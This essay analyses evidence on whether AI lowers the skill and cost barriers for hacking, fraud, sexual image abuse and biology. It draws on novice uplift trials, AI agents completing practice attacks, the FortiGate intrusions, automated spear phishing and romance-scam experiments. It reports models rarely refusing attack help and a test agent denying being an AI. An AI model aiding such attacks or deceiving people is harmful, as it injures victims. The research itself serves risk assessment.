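"Script kiddies" are unskilled hackers who run tools that other people wrote. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, focuses on them because they stood to gain the most from AI-written code. The researchers devised eight attack tasks that a beginner with few resources might realistically try, covering five categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They split each task into steps, which experts checked for feasibility, and asked ten models for help one step at a time. The models rarely refused, even where they recognised the danger in a separate evaluation, and most produced functionally complete code.

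In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with AI-written code or with the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, one group or the other would lead on at least seven tasks about 7 per cent of the time. A second analysis, which combined the effects on the eight tasks, was less conclusive. A random participant with the code had an estimated 59 per cent chance of outdoing a random one without it, but the interval of 46 to 72 per cent included 50, which means no effect.

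People who complete an extra step with AI may have gained a new ability or just saved time on earlier steps. The pattern across participants is better evidence of a gain in skill. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI help, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers on average. If AI had only saved labour, it would have helped the strong performers too. However, some of this narrowing may be due to chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time with or without help.

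*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute and carried out by RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to leading chatbots of 2025 and had everyone attempt three complete attacks on practice systems. The effects on completion were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

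The trial reported completion and speed separately, so it offers some evidence on both sides of the test. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background, as one would expect if it lowered the skill floor. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The speed comparison covers only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed. AI could therefore have saved individuals more time than the comparison suggests.

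AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, some motivation to carry on, or both. Motivation would be a different kind of help from skill or saved labour. Refusals may have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up at least three times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models publicly available as of April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every challenge in under an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

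This is the strongest evidence of a lower skill floor in hacking. People with technical backgrounds had up to eight hours and a 2025 chatbot, and almost none completed the harder challenges. Now the user mainly needs to be able to install the agent. The skill floor has fallen even though such a user has learned nothing about hacking. The time limit leaves a little doubt, because some of those participants might have succeeded alone in a month. The larger limitation is that RAND's challenges were practice systems rather than real targets, with no defenders watching for an intruder. Researchers, rather than novices, also operated the agent.

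IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams had sizeable productivity gains with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Unlike the earlier evidence, this looks more like saved labour for experts than a lower skill floor for beginners. However, this was not a randomised trial, and the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

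### What criminals could already do without AI

Even a large effect in a trial may matter little if unskilled criminals already had other ways to get the same result. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years, for signs of AI use. They found little evidence that AI was helping people overcome skill barriers. Coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled. Those with little skill found AI-written code less useful than the pre-made scripts that had circulated for years.

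Many cybercriminals sell a service rather than a tool, so a customer can pay for an attack without knowing how to carry it out. That customer fails the test as an individual but could already cause the harm with enough money. If AI replaces the hired specialist, the customer mainly saves the fee.

The newcomers whom AI helps most may be the least visible in forum posts, because a beginner who gets everything from a chatbot has less reason to ask strangers for help. Hughes and colleagues also left out organised crime groups and state hackers, and they published in March 2026, before RAND tested its agents. Their findings are good evidence that the chatbots and coding tools of the preceding years did not transform the underground, but weaker evidence about agents that carry out an attack from start to finish.

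A lower skill floor might also change what kind of person becomes dangerous. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also instils a moral code. On this argument, AI provides the skill without the moral training. The argument fits medicine better than cybercrime, because Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking forums value the social ties and shared identity as much as the knowledge. A long apprenticeship there may therefore draw people further into crime.

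### The FortiGate break-ins

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an intruder compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the intruder as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low-to-medium technical ability, probably motivated by money. The intruder relied on AI throughout the campaign, using at least two commercial services. Amazon's investigators know this in unusual detail because the intruder left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

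The number of devices measures volume, not skill. The intruder got in by finding login pages exposed to the internet and trying commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. AWS judged that this person could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks. Someone with those skills could very probably have broken into one such device without AI, so at this stage AI mainly saved labour.

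The custom software is harder to classify. The intruder had so many AI-written programs, in several programming languages, that Amazon would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. One person might have written a few of them slowly without AI. But Amazon also found that the intruder struggled with custom development, so they may have been unable to write some of the programs themselves, even with more time.

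The strongest evidence for a lower skill floor comes from what the intruder did after breaking in. The intruder took over the systems that manage user accounts at several organisations and copied complete databases of login details. The methods and tools were well known, and AI supplied the commands and step-by-step plans. In one case the intruder gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach machines that were still inaccessible. AWS does not report whether the resulting plan worked.

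When a target was well protected, or conditions differed from the plan, the intruder could not adapt and moved on to an easier victim. AI had evidently not turned this person into an expert, though it could still have added a great deal of skill. AWS presents the campaign as an example of AI lowering the technical barrier, yet says the intruder's advantage lay in efficiency and scale, "not in deeper technical skill".

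AI seems to have saved labour in the first break-ins and probably added some skill inside the networks. To confirm this, investigators would need to know what the same person had managed before using AI, which Amazon does not report. A more careful intruder would have left far less evidence, so cases this well documented may over-represent careless and unskilled people.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the attackers used Claude Code to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That is a much larger share than most criminals are known to delegate, but it is not evidence of a lower skill floor. Hughes and colleagues note that such cases almost always involve states or groups linked to them, and that the AI in this campaign coordinated ordinary, freely available tools. A state-linked group could presumably have done the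 same work by hand with more staff.

### Google's September 2026 report

Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that AI lets attackers operate at a scale more typical of larger, better-resourced groups, including those tied to governments. SecurityWeek covered the report under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding about skill, but a group short of staff and money can still consist of experts.

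Google's main example was an attacker who stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and written instructions to assemble a set of agents that did the scanning and harvesting and fixed their own errors. By this account, the attacker could already break into a cloud system, and AI saved labour afterwards. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) says the agents were also used for the initial break-in, which would leave the attacker's own ability unclear.

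The press accounts also differ on who did it. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a group that has written malware good enough for others to copy, while SiliconANGLE describes an unnamed actor with a suspected financial motive. If it was TeamPCP, the attackers were almost certainly skilled.

Google had not at that point seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. This trend will make the test harder to apply. Investigators usually judge an attacker's skill by the quality of the attack, but the more of the work the agents do, the less investigators can infer about the person who launched it. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, now assumes that every threat actor uses AI in some way, and if he is right,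 investigators have no attackers without AI left for comparison.

### Fraud

Almost anyone can write a dishonest message in their own language, so using AI to write it saves labour. The same is true when a chatbot keeps up a romance scam's daily conversations with dozens of victims. Voice cloning lowers the skill required, because few people could convincingly imitate a victim's relative unaided. Writing in a foreign language falls in between. A fraudster who speaks only English could not write a letter in Japanese unaided, but translation software was already available, so much of the gain from AI is in fluency and speed.

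The main evidence on newcomers to fraud is the opinion of people who fight it. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held five workshops with 43 experts in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harm on online platforms. Each six-hour workshop covered one field, such as scams or child safety. One scam expert predicted more individual fraudsters, including people who had never committed fraud and might now think it easy enough to try. Another said that fraud had already become easier and faster, needed less skill and cost less, and that scammers were doing more of it as a result. This second remark does not separate the changes in skill, cost and volume.

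Experts who handle cases every day notice new methods before anyone has counted them, and they can explain how an operation works. But they cannot reliably estimate how common a method is, because they see only the cases that reach them. They also usually cannot tell whether a particular fraudster would have failed without AI, because they see the scam but not the fraudster's earlier attempts.

The workshop format also adds some uncertainty. Participants talked as a group, so agreement among eight or ten people should not be counted as eight or ten independent observations. The organisers, several of them from Google, gave a lesson on generative AI before asking what it would change, and Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop design may have influenced the answers. The last workshop took place in January 2025, so the experts were describing much weaker models than today's. Interviews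 with offenders would give more direct evidence of skill, because offenders know what they tried before, though they might have reasons to lie.

Reuters journalists ran a more concrete test in 2025 with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard. They got popular chatbots to write phishing e-mails and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers, about 11 per cent of whom clicked on a link. The test showed that chatbot-written messages can fool people in a group that fraudsters often target. It did not measure uplift, because no volunteers received messages written without AI. It also provides little evidence about the skill floor, because the journalists and Heiding could have written such e-mails themselves.

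Hughes and colleagues argue that administration, customer management and getting the money out matter more to a criminal business than technical skill, so writing may not be what keeps most people out of fraud. A newcomer with a perfect message still needs victims' contact details and a way to receive payments that a bank will not block. The workshops and the Reuters test did not measure how much AI helps with those steps.

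### Sexual image abuse

Before AI image generators, making a convincing sexual fake of a real person took editing software and practice. An expert in Kelley and colleagues' workshops recalled that "you had to have expertise, you had to have time", and said that people now need neither. The same tool can save labour for one user and replace missing skill for another. An experienced photo editor saves an evening's work, while a 14-year-old who has never edited a picture can make a realistic image instead of the crude collage they could have made without the tool.

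Early AI methods still required some expertise. Making a general image model depict a particular person meant retraining it on photographs of them. Low-rank adaptation made this much easier by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt report that an add-on can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes to train on a powerful home computer. They found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants designed to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022.

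Sharing lowers the skill floor further because only one person has to do the training, and everyone else can download the result and need only know how to run an image generator. Kelley and colleagues' participants described offenders in child abuse communities working together to adapt models and share technical tips, so the least skilled members can rely on the most skilled. The download figures measure how far these tools have spread, but not how many people made abusive images or how many had been unable to do so before.

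Hughes and colleagues distinguish this kind of specialist adaptation from products that allow abuse "out of the box". Their example is the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which people used in early 2026 to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users of such a product don't have to train or install anything. Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are similarly easy to use.

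Teenagers' use of nudification apps is the clearest sign of how low the skill floor now is. The workshop participants raised concerns about this use, and one described high school students and teachers as targets. These remarks don't establish how common the abuse is, but even a few untrained teenagers making realistic images would show that the task no longer requires expertise.

This also explains why nobody runs a novice trial, since the result would be obvious in advance. Suppose four people had an app, four had only ordinary editing software and an hour to learn it, and all of the first group but none of the second produced a realistic fake. Chance alone would split the groups that completely about 3 times in 100, so eight people could be enough for a significant result. Active Site's biology trial would have needed hundreds to detect even a doubling. Ethics is a smaller obstacle than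 it seems, because participants could alter a harmless feature of a consenting adult's photograph. But once nearly everyone can make a realistic fake, it is more useful to study how many people choose to make them.

### How directly researchers observe skill

| Field | Best controlled evidence on skill | What else reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | randomised trials with novices, including laboratory work | notebooks and chat transcripts from those trials |
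| Hacking | randomised trials and agent tests on practice systems | files and records from real attacks, when investigators obtain them |
| Fraud | a phishing test that measured recipients rather than fraudsters | experts' impressions |
| Image abuse | none, and little need for one | the tools themselves, which plainly ask almost nothing of the user |

Biology has the most direct measurements of what unskilled people can do, but they come from harmless tasks in a stocked laboratory. Hacking is the only one of the four fields with both randomised trials and detailed records of real offenders. These complement each other because the trials have a comparison group and the recorded attacks faced real defenders. In image abuse, the skill required is clear from how the product works.

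Evidence on skill is weakest for fraud, even though fraud is common, partly because it is hard to tell from a scam message how skilled its sender is. A fluent e-mail might come from a practised fraudster who used AI to save ten minutes or from a beginner who could not have written it alone. A trial could measure how much AI helps beginners by asking people with no experience of fraud to write persuasive but harmless messages, with and without AI, and testing both sets on volunteers. This would provide the comparison that the Reuters test lacked, without needing a laboratory or a practice network.

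## Lower marginal cost per attempt

AI can reduce the labour each attempt at a crime takes without giving anyone a new skill. Saving ten minutes on one e-mail gains a practised fraudster almost nothing, but over 10,000 e-mails it saves nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Whether this leads to more harm depends on how often the e-mails work and whether labour was limiting the fraudster.

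### Set-up cost, marginal cost and cost per success

*Set-up cost* is what an operation spends before its first attempt, for example on software, equipment or training. Each attempt adds a marginal cost. A charity that posts appeal letters pays a designer once, but pays for paper and a stamp for each letter. Hiring a cheaper designer saves the charity the same amount however many letters it posts, but cheaper stamps save it much only if it posts many letters.

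Neither figure tells the charity what it spends to get one donation. That is the cost per success: the cost per attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If S is the set-up cost, n the number of attempts, c the marginal cost and p the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

**cost per success = (S / n + c) / p**

Ignoring set-up costs, a fraudulent message that costs one cent and fools one recipient in 10,000 costs $100 per victim. A message that costs $5 and fools one in ten costs $50 per victim, so the more expensive message is more cost-effective. AI can lower the cost per success by reducing the cost per attempt (c) or raising the probability of success (p), and the cost per success alone doesn't show which changed.

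### Why personal attacks were too expensive to run in bulk

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explained why most people never experience most attacks, even if they neglect basic precautions. It divided attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. A non-scalable attack requires separate work for each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

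For the same money, an attacker can reach far more people with mass e-mail than by working on each target individually. In one documented spam campaign, the senders sent 350 million e-mails and earned about $2,800. If they only broke even, each e-mail cost them less than a thousandth of a cent. An attacker who spent one hour per target, at the American minimum wage, could reach 386 people for $2,800.

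Personal messages do work better. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing fooled 16 per cent of recipients and targeted phishing 72 per cent. But the spam campaign earned so little per message that even a 4.5-fold improvement would have justified spending only about $0.00002 more on each one. That would pay for about a hundredth of a second of minimum-wage labour, so anyone who wanted to personalise messages on that scale had to automate the work completely.

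A targeted attacker could still compete by choosing richer victims. If a spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, but the targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attacker has to fool ten times the share of recipients to earn the same. This works only where wealth is concentrated and outsiders can see who has it. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, according to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, so such an attacker ignores almost everyone.

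The argument depends on two premises: that researching and persuading a particular person takes human labour, and that most people have too little to steal to repay that labour. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates both with pet names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) still classed well-researched phishing as non-scalable for this reason. A language model that can search the web and write a message removes the need for human labour, but it doesn't increase the amount that can be stolen from the average victim.

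### Automated spear phishing

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early study by Fred Heiding and others, estimated that automating research on victims would make personalized phishing take about as little time as generic phishing. It assumed a success rate of 66 per cent and left testing to a later study.

That test came the following year. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for a named person, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an e-mail based on it. They randomly divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link:

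- 12 per cent clicked on an ordinary phishing e-mail, which served as the control;
- 54 per cent clicked on an e-mail written by human experts;
- 54 per cent clicked on e-mails that the AI tool produced by itself;
- 56 per cent clicked on AI e-mails that a person had checked and could correct.

The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent. However, the participants had already told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to find. They also expected marketing e-mails, though not phishing. With about 25 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true gap of 25 percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't establish that AI equalled the experts.

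The saving in labour was much clearer. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, they needed about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 to write the e-mail. The tool did both for about four cents. Checking and correcting its work took a person under three minutes.

Heiding and colleagues then modelled the profit. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one. They took that rate from legitimate marketing because they found no credible figure for crime. They valued the attacker's time at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, or at a Russian wage of $5.47. The table shows the cost per success, calculated from their inputs at the American wage.

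| | Ordinary phishing | Human expert | Automated AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time per e-mail | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other costs per e-mail | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Total cost per e-mail | $8.65 | $17.29 | $0.63 |
| Share who click | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Cost per click | $75 | $32 | $1.16 |
| Cost per paying victim | about $3,200 | about $1,360 | about $50 |

The expert's e-mail costs twice as much as the ordinary one but less than half as much per click, because far more recipients click on it. AI cuts the cost per click by a further 96 per cent without raising the click rate. On these assumptions, only the automated e-mail costs less per victim than the $136 each victim brings in. It earns about $66 an hour after paying for the attacker's time, while the expert's e-mail loses about $31 an hour.

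The comparison overstates the experts' time per recipient, though. They wrote one message, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to everyone in their group, but the comparison counts 30 minutes for each recipient. Spread over 25 people, half an hour is little more than a minute each, about the same as the automated tool. Heiding and colleagues reply that one message would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which is probably true. The time saved by AI is therefore largest when the targets have little in common.

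The tool took about 260 hours to build, which the researchers valued at $16,120. At the Russian wage, an attacker would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that set-up cost. The number falls to about 2,900 if 7.9 per cent of clicks earn the attacker money, and rises to about 54,000 if only 0.6 per cent do. Coding agents have improved considerably since 2024 and have probably reduced the set-up cost, which would make automation worthwhile for smaller campaigns.

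The earlier click rate may be too high. In a 2025 Reuters test, about 11 per cent of older volunteers clicked on chatbot-written e-mails. That test used a different population and a simpler method, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. But at 11 per cent, with the other inputs unchanged, the cost per paying victim rises to about $240 and the fraud loses money. Full automation can make up for a much lower click rate. If the attacker also stops spending a minute on each e-mail, the cost falls to about $19 and the fraud is profitable again.

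Even so, an AI-written e-mail at five cents costs about 6,000 times as much as one of Herley's spam messages, which would have ruined the spammers. The e-mails are profitable in Heiding and colleagues' model because they expect each one to bring in about $1.70 on average, some 200,000 times what each spam message earned. Most of the profit therefore depends on assumptions about what happens after a recipient clicks, which the experiment did not test.

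### Romance scams

Spear phishing usually needs one good message, but a romance-baiting scam needs weeks of conversation, in which the scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim before suggesting a fake investment. Criminal groups, many of them in South-East Asia, run such scams from guarded compounds and force trafficked people to do much of the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

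The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims or built trust with them, mostly by following scripts and detailed playbooks. The other 13 per cent managed the operation, extracted and laundered the money, and ran the technology. These shares cover a single division and count people rather than costs. A senior specialist presumably costs more than a trafficked worker, so conversations with victims may account for much less than 87 per cent of spending.

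All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, typically to translate, polish messages or draft replies from the chat history. Some groups were testing whether one worker could use AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage by itself.

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment in which each participant chatted by text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent that made small typing errors, delayed its replies and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

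Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent installed the app for the AI and 18 per cent for the human. They also reported trusting the AI more, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 such experiments.

The result on trust is better supported than the result on compliance. Ten people complied with the AI and four with the human, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance alone would produce so large a gap about 3 times in 100. If none of them did, it would do so about 18 times in 100. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have just preferred one app. The experiment also differs from real scams, in which scammers have months of practice and victims aren't told to keep chatting. It does show that an AI agent could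 keep up the conversation for a week without most participants concluding that it was a machine.

Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to replacing the scam groups' workers with AI, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as model prices fall and police raids make compounds more expensive to run.

Automating the conversations would also leave other costs in place. Workers described paying $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a false profile. Every group handed promising victims to senior staff for the final stage, which insiders considered too important to automate. A division that replaced its 260 or so conversation workers could handle the same number of victims with about 40 people. To handle ten times as many, it would probably need more senior staff.

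### Buying hacking performance with computation

A fraudster saves money when AI replaces labour. A hacker can also spend more money on AI to get better results, simply by letting it run for longer or more often. If one run finds a usable flaw with probability p, then k independent runs find at least one with probability

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each run independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent over 100 runs and more than 99 per cent over 500. The operator needs no extra skill to make the additional runs.

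*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a program's source code and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. Many copies ran in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack program the next morning.

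Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the successful ones. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them reliably. Without such a check, an unskilled operator who runs a model 500 times cannot tell which of the resulting reports are right.

Computation can also help with long attacks. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of completing an attack by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. In their view, the best public indicator of whether AI agents can complete such chains comes from tests by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps would complete all of them only 19 per cent of the time. If extra computation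 allows a second, independent try at every step, the chance of completing each one rises to 99.75 per cent and the chance of finishing the attack rises to 92 per cent.

That arithmetic is an illustration, and it overstates the attacker's chances, because an agent that misunderstands a step may fail the same way every time, and a failed attempt on a defended network may alert the defenders. Anterola and colleagues warn that results on the simulated network don't directly estimate success in real crime.

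Some flaws also remain hard to find even with extra spending. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested models on mistakes in an application's rules, such as the rules for who may do what. No memory-checking tool can confirm these mistakes. The main test allowed each attempt 20 minutes and $5. When the researchers raised the limits, eight attempts succeeded, but five of those finished within the old limits, so a second try may have mattered more than a larger budget. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18, part of it on trying 10,000 identification numbers in turn, and ran out of time without proposing an answer.

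### What it costs to find a software flaw

Published figures for the cost of using AI to find a flaw range from less than a dollar to thousands of dollars, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest figures come from tests with known answers. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study of tools by the security company Snyk, ran AI agents on 20 applications at a cost of $0.47 to $21.92 per known flaw found. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) gave several agents the same ten tasks and included failed runs in the cost. Using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one agent solved all ten tasks for $8.58 ($0.86 per success) and another solved five for $49.34 ($9.87 per success), so the software around a model can change the cost more than tenfold.

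Searching for unknown flaws costs more. In November 2026, *Mjolnir* reported that its agents cost between $7.62 and $180.03 per run on a piece of firmware, the software built into hardware. Simpler agents cost about $4 per run, but they didn't review their findings or demonstrate that the flaw was real.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is the most widely quoted case. One run found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" other findings. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, take that to mean 24 to 48 and calculate a cost of at most $417 to $833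 per reported finding.

A reported finding is still not something an attacker can use. Pesoli and colleagues set out what the full cost should include, which in slightly simplified form is

**cost per exploitable flaw = (searching + checking + proving impact) / (reports × share that are real flaws × share of those that are exploitable)**

Human checking can easily cost more than running the model. In Snyk's test, the family of agents that included the cheapest one produced between 4.8 and 7.9 reports for every known flaw it found. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs at least half an hour per report and costs at least $100 an hour. At that rate, reviewing 4.8 reports costs at least $240, about 500 times the $0.47 spent on the model. Some of the extra reports may describe real flaws missing from the answer key, but someone has to read them to find out.

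AI can help check whether reported bugs are real. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), agents built on older models filtered out false reports for between 0.3 and 19 cents per task. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems using a newer model, Mythos Preview, and considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers.

The share of reports worth acting on is disputed. Anthropic sent 112 reports about the Firefox browser to its maker, Mozilla. Carlini and colleagues say all 112 were real bugs, while Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 as security vulnerabilities, a success rate of 20 per cent. Both can be right, since many bugs have no security consequences, but the cost per success is about five times higher if only vulnerabilities count as successes.

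The largest collection of findings is mostly unchecked. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by May 2026, of which outside firms had reviewed 1,900. About 91 per cent of those reviewed were real, though the firms probably received the most promising ones. The model also tended to overrate severity. Of eight published flaws it had rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent review. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars.

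Turning a flaw into a working attack costs extra. Anthropic built an attack on a known Linux flaw for under $2,000. Earlier, it spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to attack Firefox and got two crude successes, both in a test version with important protections removed. By contrast, a broker offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a complete, secret way into an iPhone. Pesoli and colleagues point out that this price reflects secrecy, reliability and scarcity as well as production cost, so it does not fall automatically when searching for flaws becomes cheaper.

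Most of these figures also describe defenders, whose costs differ from an attacker's. A defender has to fix the flaws it finds without breaking anything else. An attacker can skip the repairs and stop at the first flaw that works, but that flaw has to be in a system that a worthwhile target uses.

### Sexual image abuse

AI lowers the cost of each additional image mainly by removing the need for somebody to work on it. A person who commissions a sexual fake from a human editor pays for the editor's time on every picture. Once an automated service is running, each picture needs only computing time. Someone who runs a model on a home computer pays little more than the cost of electricity.

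Adapting a model to depict a particular person is partly a set-up cost and partly a marginal cost. The 15 minutes of training that Hawkins and colleagues describe must be repeated for each new victim, but not for further pictures of the same victim. Adapted models can also be shared. The variants they counted had more than 400 downloads each on average, so a single training session could serve hundreds of users, although the average probably combines a few very popular variants with many that hardly anyone used.

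Prices are an imperfect guide to these costs. The price of a commission includes the editor's profit and a premium for legal risk, and a service may give some images away to attract customers. A fair comparison would also have to be between similar products, since a long edited video takes far more work than a single still. However, the price is the cost that matters to someone deciding whether to make an image. Automation may also remove a deterrent that prices don't reflect, which is having to tell another person whom one wants to abuse.

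### Biology

In biology, AI mainly saves labour on design and planning. In the crop-defence exercise in Anthropic's 2026 system card, graders judged that teams had saved weeks of work, which suggests that this saving could be large. But an attempt to make a pathogen also needs equipment, materials, a place to work and time for organisms to grow. If planning accounted for a fifth of the total cost, making it free would cut the total by only a fifth.

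The risk of detection also grows with the number of attempts, since every order and every additional week of work gives someone another chance to notice. AI could reduce this risk indirectly if better advice led to fewer failures and so fewer repeat purchases, but it can't remove a supplier's checks.

Few studies have measured these costs. Active Site's laboratory trial allows a rough estimate of labour per success, though it can't show how AI affects spending on equipment and materials. Assuming full attendance, each participant worked 156 hours, which comes to about 3,000 hours per completion of the core sequence with AI and about 2,400 without it. The difference rests on four completions with AI and five without, too few to show that AI increased the labour required. AI users succeeded faster at cell culture, which suggests that AI saved labour on that task.

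Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical threshold for biological risk using the formula they applied to hacking, but concluded that the evidence was too limited. Claims that AI has made biological attacks "cheaper" apply only to planning until someone records what a complete attempt costs with and without AI.

### When cheaper attempts add little harm

An attacker makes another attempt if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Cheaper attempts therefore add harm only where some targets used to be slightly too expensive to attack, someone wants to attack them, and nothing else prevents it.

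Worthwhile targets can be hard to find. Herley's 2016 paper gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative. A positive mammogram, which has decades of research behind it, is only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

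Lower costs ease this problem considerably. Suppose AI reduces the cost of an attempt from about $17 to five cents, as in the phishing model without the minute of human time. The attacker then needs only one success in about 7,000 attempts, and a sign that is one and a half times as common among worthwhile targets as among others is enough. Attackers can therefore manage with poorer information about whom to attack, and can target many people they used to ignore. Lower costs don't help if the targets have nothing to take, or if collecting the information costs more than the attempt, which is possible at five cents.

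Attackers may also have little use for cheaper discovery of software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that more than 14,000 attack programs existed for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025. By the end of December, real attacks had been confirmed on only about 1 per cent of all flaws published that year. Criminals often have easier ways in. In Verizon's 2025 data, 22 per cent of breaches began with stolen or misused login details, 20 per cent with software flaws and 16 per cent with phishing. If attackers already have more flaws than they use, cheaper discovery helps mainly those who need a new and secret one.

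Experts also find the demand for more attempts hardest to predict. Murray and colleagues asked nine security specialists how AI would change one type of attack. The specialists' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success.

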